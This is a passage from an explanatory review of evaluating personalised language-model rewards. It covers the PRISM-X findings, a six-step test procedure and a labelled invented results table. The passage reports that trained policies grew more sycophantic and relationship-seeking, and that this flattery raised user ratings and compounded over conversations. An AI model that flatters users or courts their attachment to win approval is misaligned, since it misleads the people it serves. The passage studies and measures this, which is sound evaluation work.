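PRISM-X and Rezk and colleagues tested different prompts, so the poor result for prompting in PRISM-X doesn't necessarily contradict their findings. The PRISM-X prompt contained demographic details, with or without a summary of the person's preferences, rather than relevant examples of past choices. The prompted models also wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the trained policies. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants no longer chose the prompted version significantly less often than the unmodified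 model. The prompted models had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that prompting probably works better with frontier models.

Approval from real users does not prove that a policy serves them well. The trained policies scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for trying to form a relationship with the user, both on ten-point scales. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after accounting for length and other traits. Extra sycophancy would therefore explain roughly 1.1 points of the trained policies' advantage, almost as much as personalisation added.

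Testing with simulated users would have missed some of these results. When GPT-4o ranked the participants' own conversations, it put the pooled policy ahead of the personalised one, while the participants ranked them the other way round. In real conversations, sycophancy from either the user or the model tended to make the other more sycophantic in the next turn. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so, so a simulation could miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.

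### A test procedure

A developer could combine the strengths of these studies in six steps:

1. Hold back each user's most recent conversations, and ask users to judge some pairs twice. Someone who picks their usual favourite 90% of the time will repeat a choice on about 82% of pairs, so repeated pairs show how accurate any prediction could be.
2. Compare the personal reward with a pooled reward trained on the same data and applied in the same way. Include a reward fitted to a different user. If that works equally well, the improvement isn't personal.
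3. Give an unmodified, current model the same evidence in its prompt, both as a short description and as retrieved past choices. Keep answers to similar lengths.
4. Let the users judge the answers blind and in random order. If a language model must replace them, choose one that played no part in training, and check it against some of the users' own choices.
5. Report results for individuals and for the worst-served tenth, with separate figures for people who usually disagree with the majority.
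6. Test every version for unwarranted agreement, safety and general ability.

These tests need a lot of data. Reliably distinguishing a true preference rate of 53% from 50% takes about 2,200 independent comparisons. For one person, 12 wins in 20 comparisons are compatible with a true win rate between 39% and 78%. Developers can often draw firmer conclusions about groups of users with similar results than about any individual.

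Developers could use one of several existing tests for the last step. *From Preference Data to Personalization* includes one with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each labeled by whether its claim is false, contested or impossible to verify. Developers should add messages with correct claims, because otherwise a policy that disputed every claim would get a perfect score.

Other side effects should be measured separately. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models without user information, with a user profile, with stored memories, and with both a profile and memories. They measured irrelevant personal remarks, sycophancy, and whether answers left out useful options. If ten options would help a user and the answers mention four, the score for useful options is 40%. Personal information worsened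 results on all three measures, by an average of 42% to 62%. The study put this information in the prompt, but the same measures would work for a policy trained on a personal reward. Safety tests should cover the rewards of many different users, since a fault may appear with only some of them.

Suppose a developer ran the whole procedure and got these invented results:

| Version | Preferred to the unmodified model | Unwarranted agreement |
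|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 10% |
| Pooled reward | 60% | 13% |
| Another user's reward | 59% | 14% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 61% | 12% |
| Personal reward | 63% | 18% |

The personal reward achieves 63%, compared with 60% for a pooled reward and 61% for prompting without any training. Reported alone, the 63% would look like a success for personalisation. The personal reward gains only 2 points over prompting and adds 6 points of unwarranted agreement. On these figures, the developer should use the prompt and release the personal reward only if a corrected version keeps its lead without the extra agreement.
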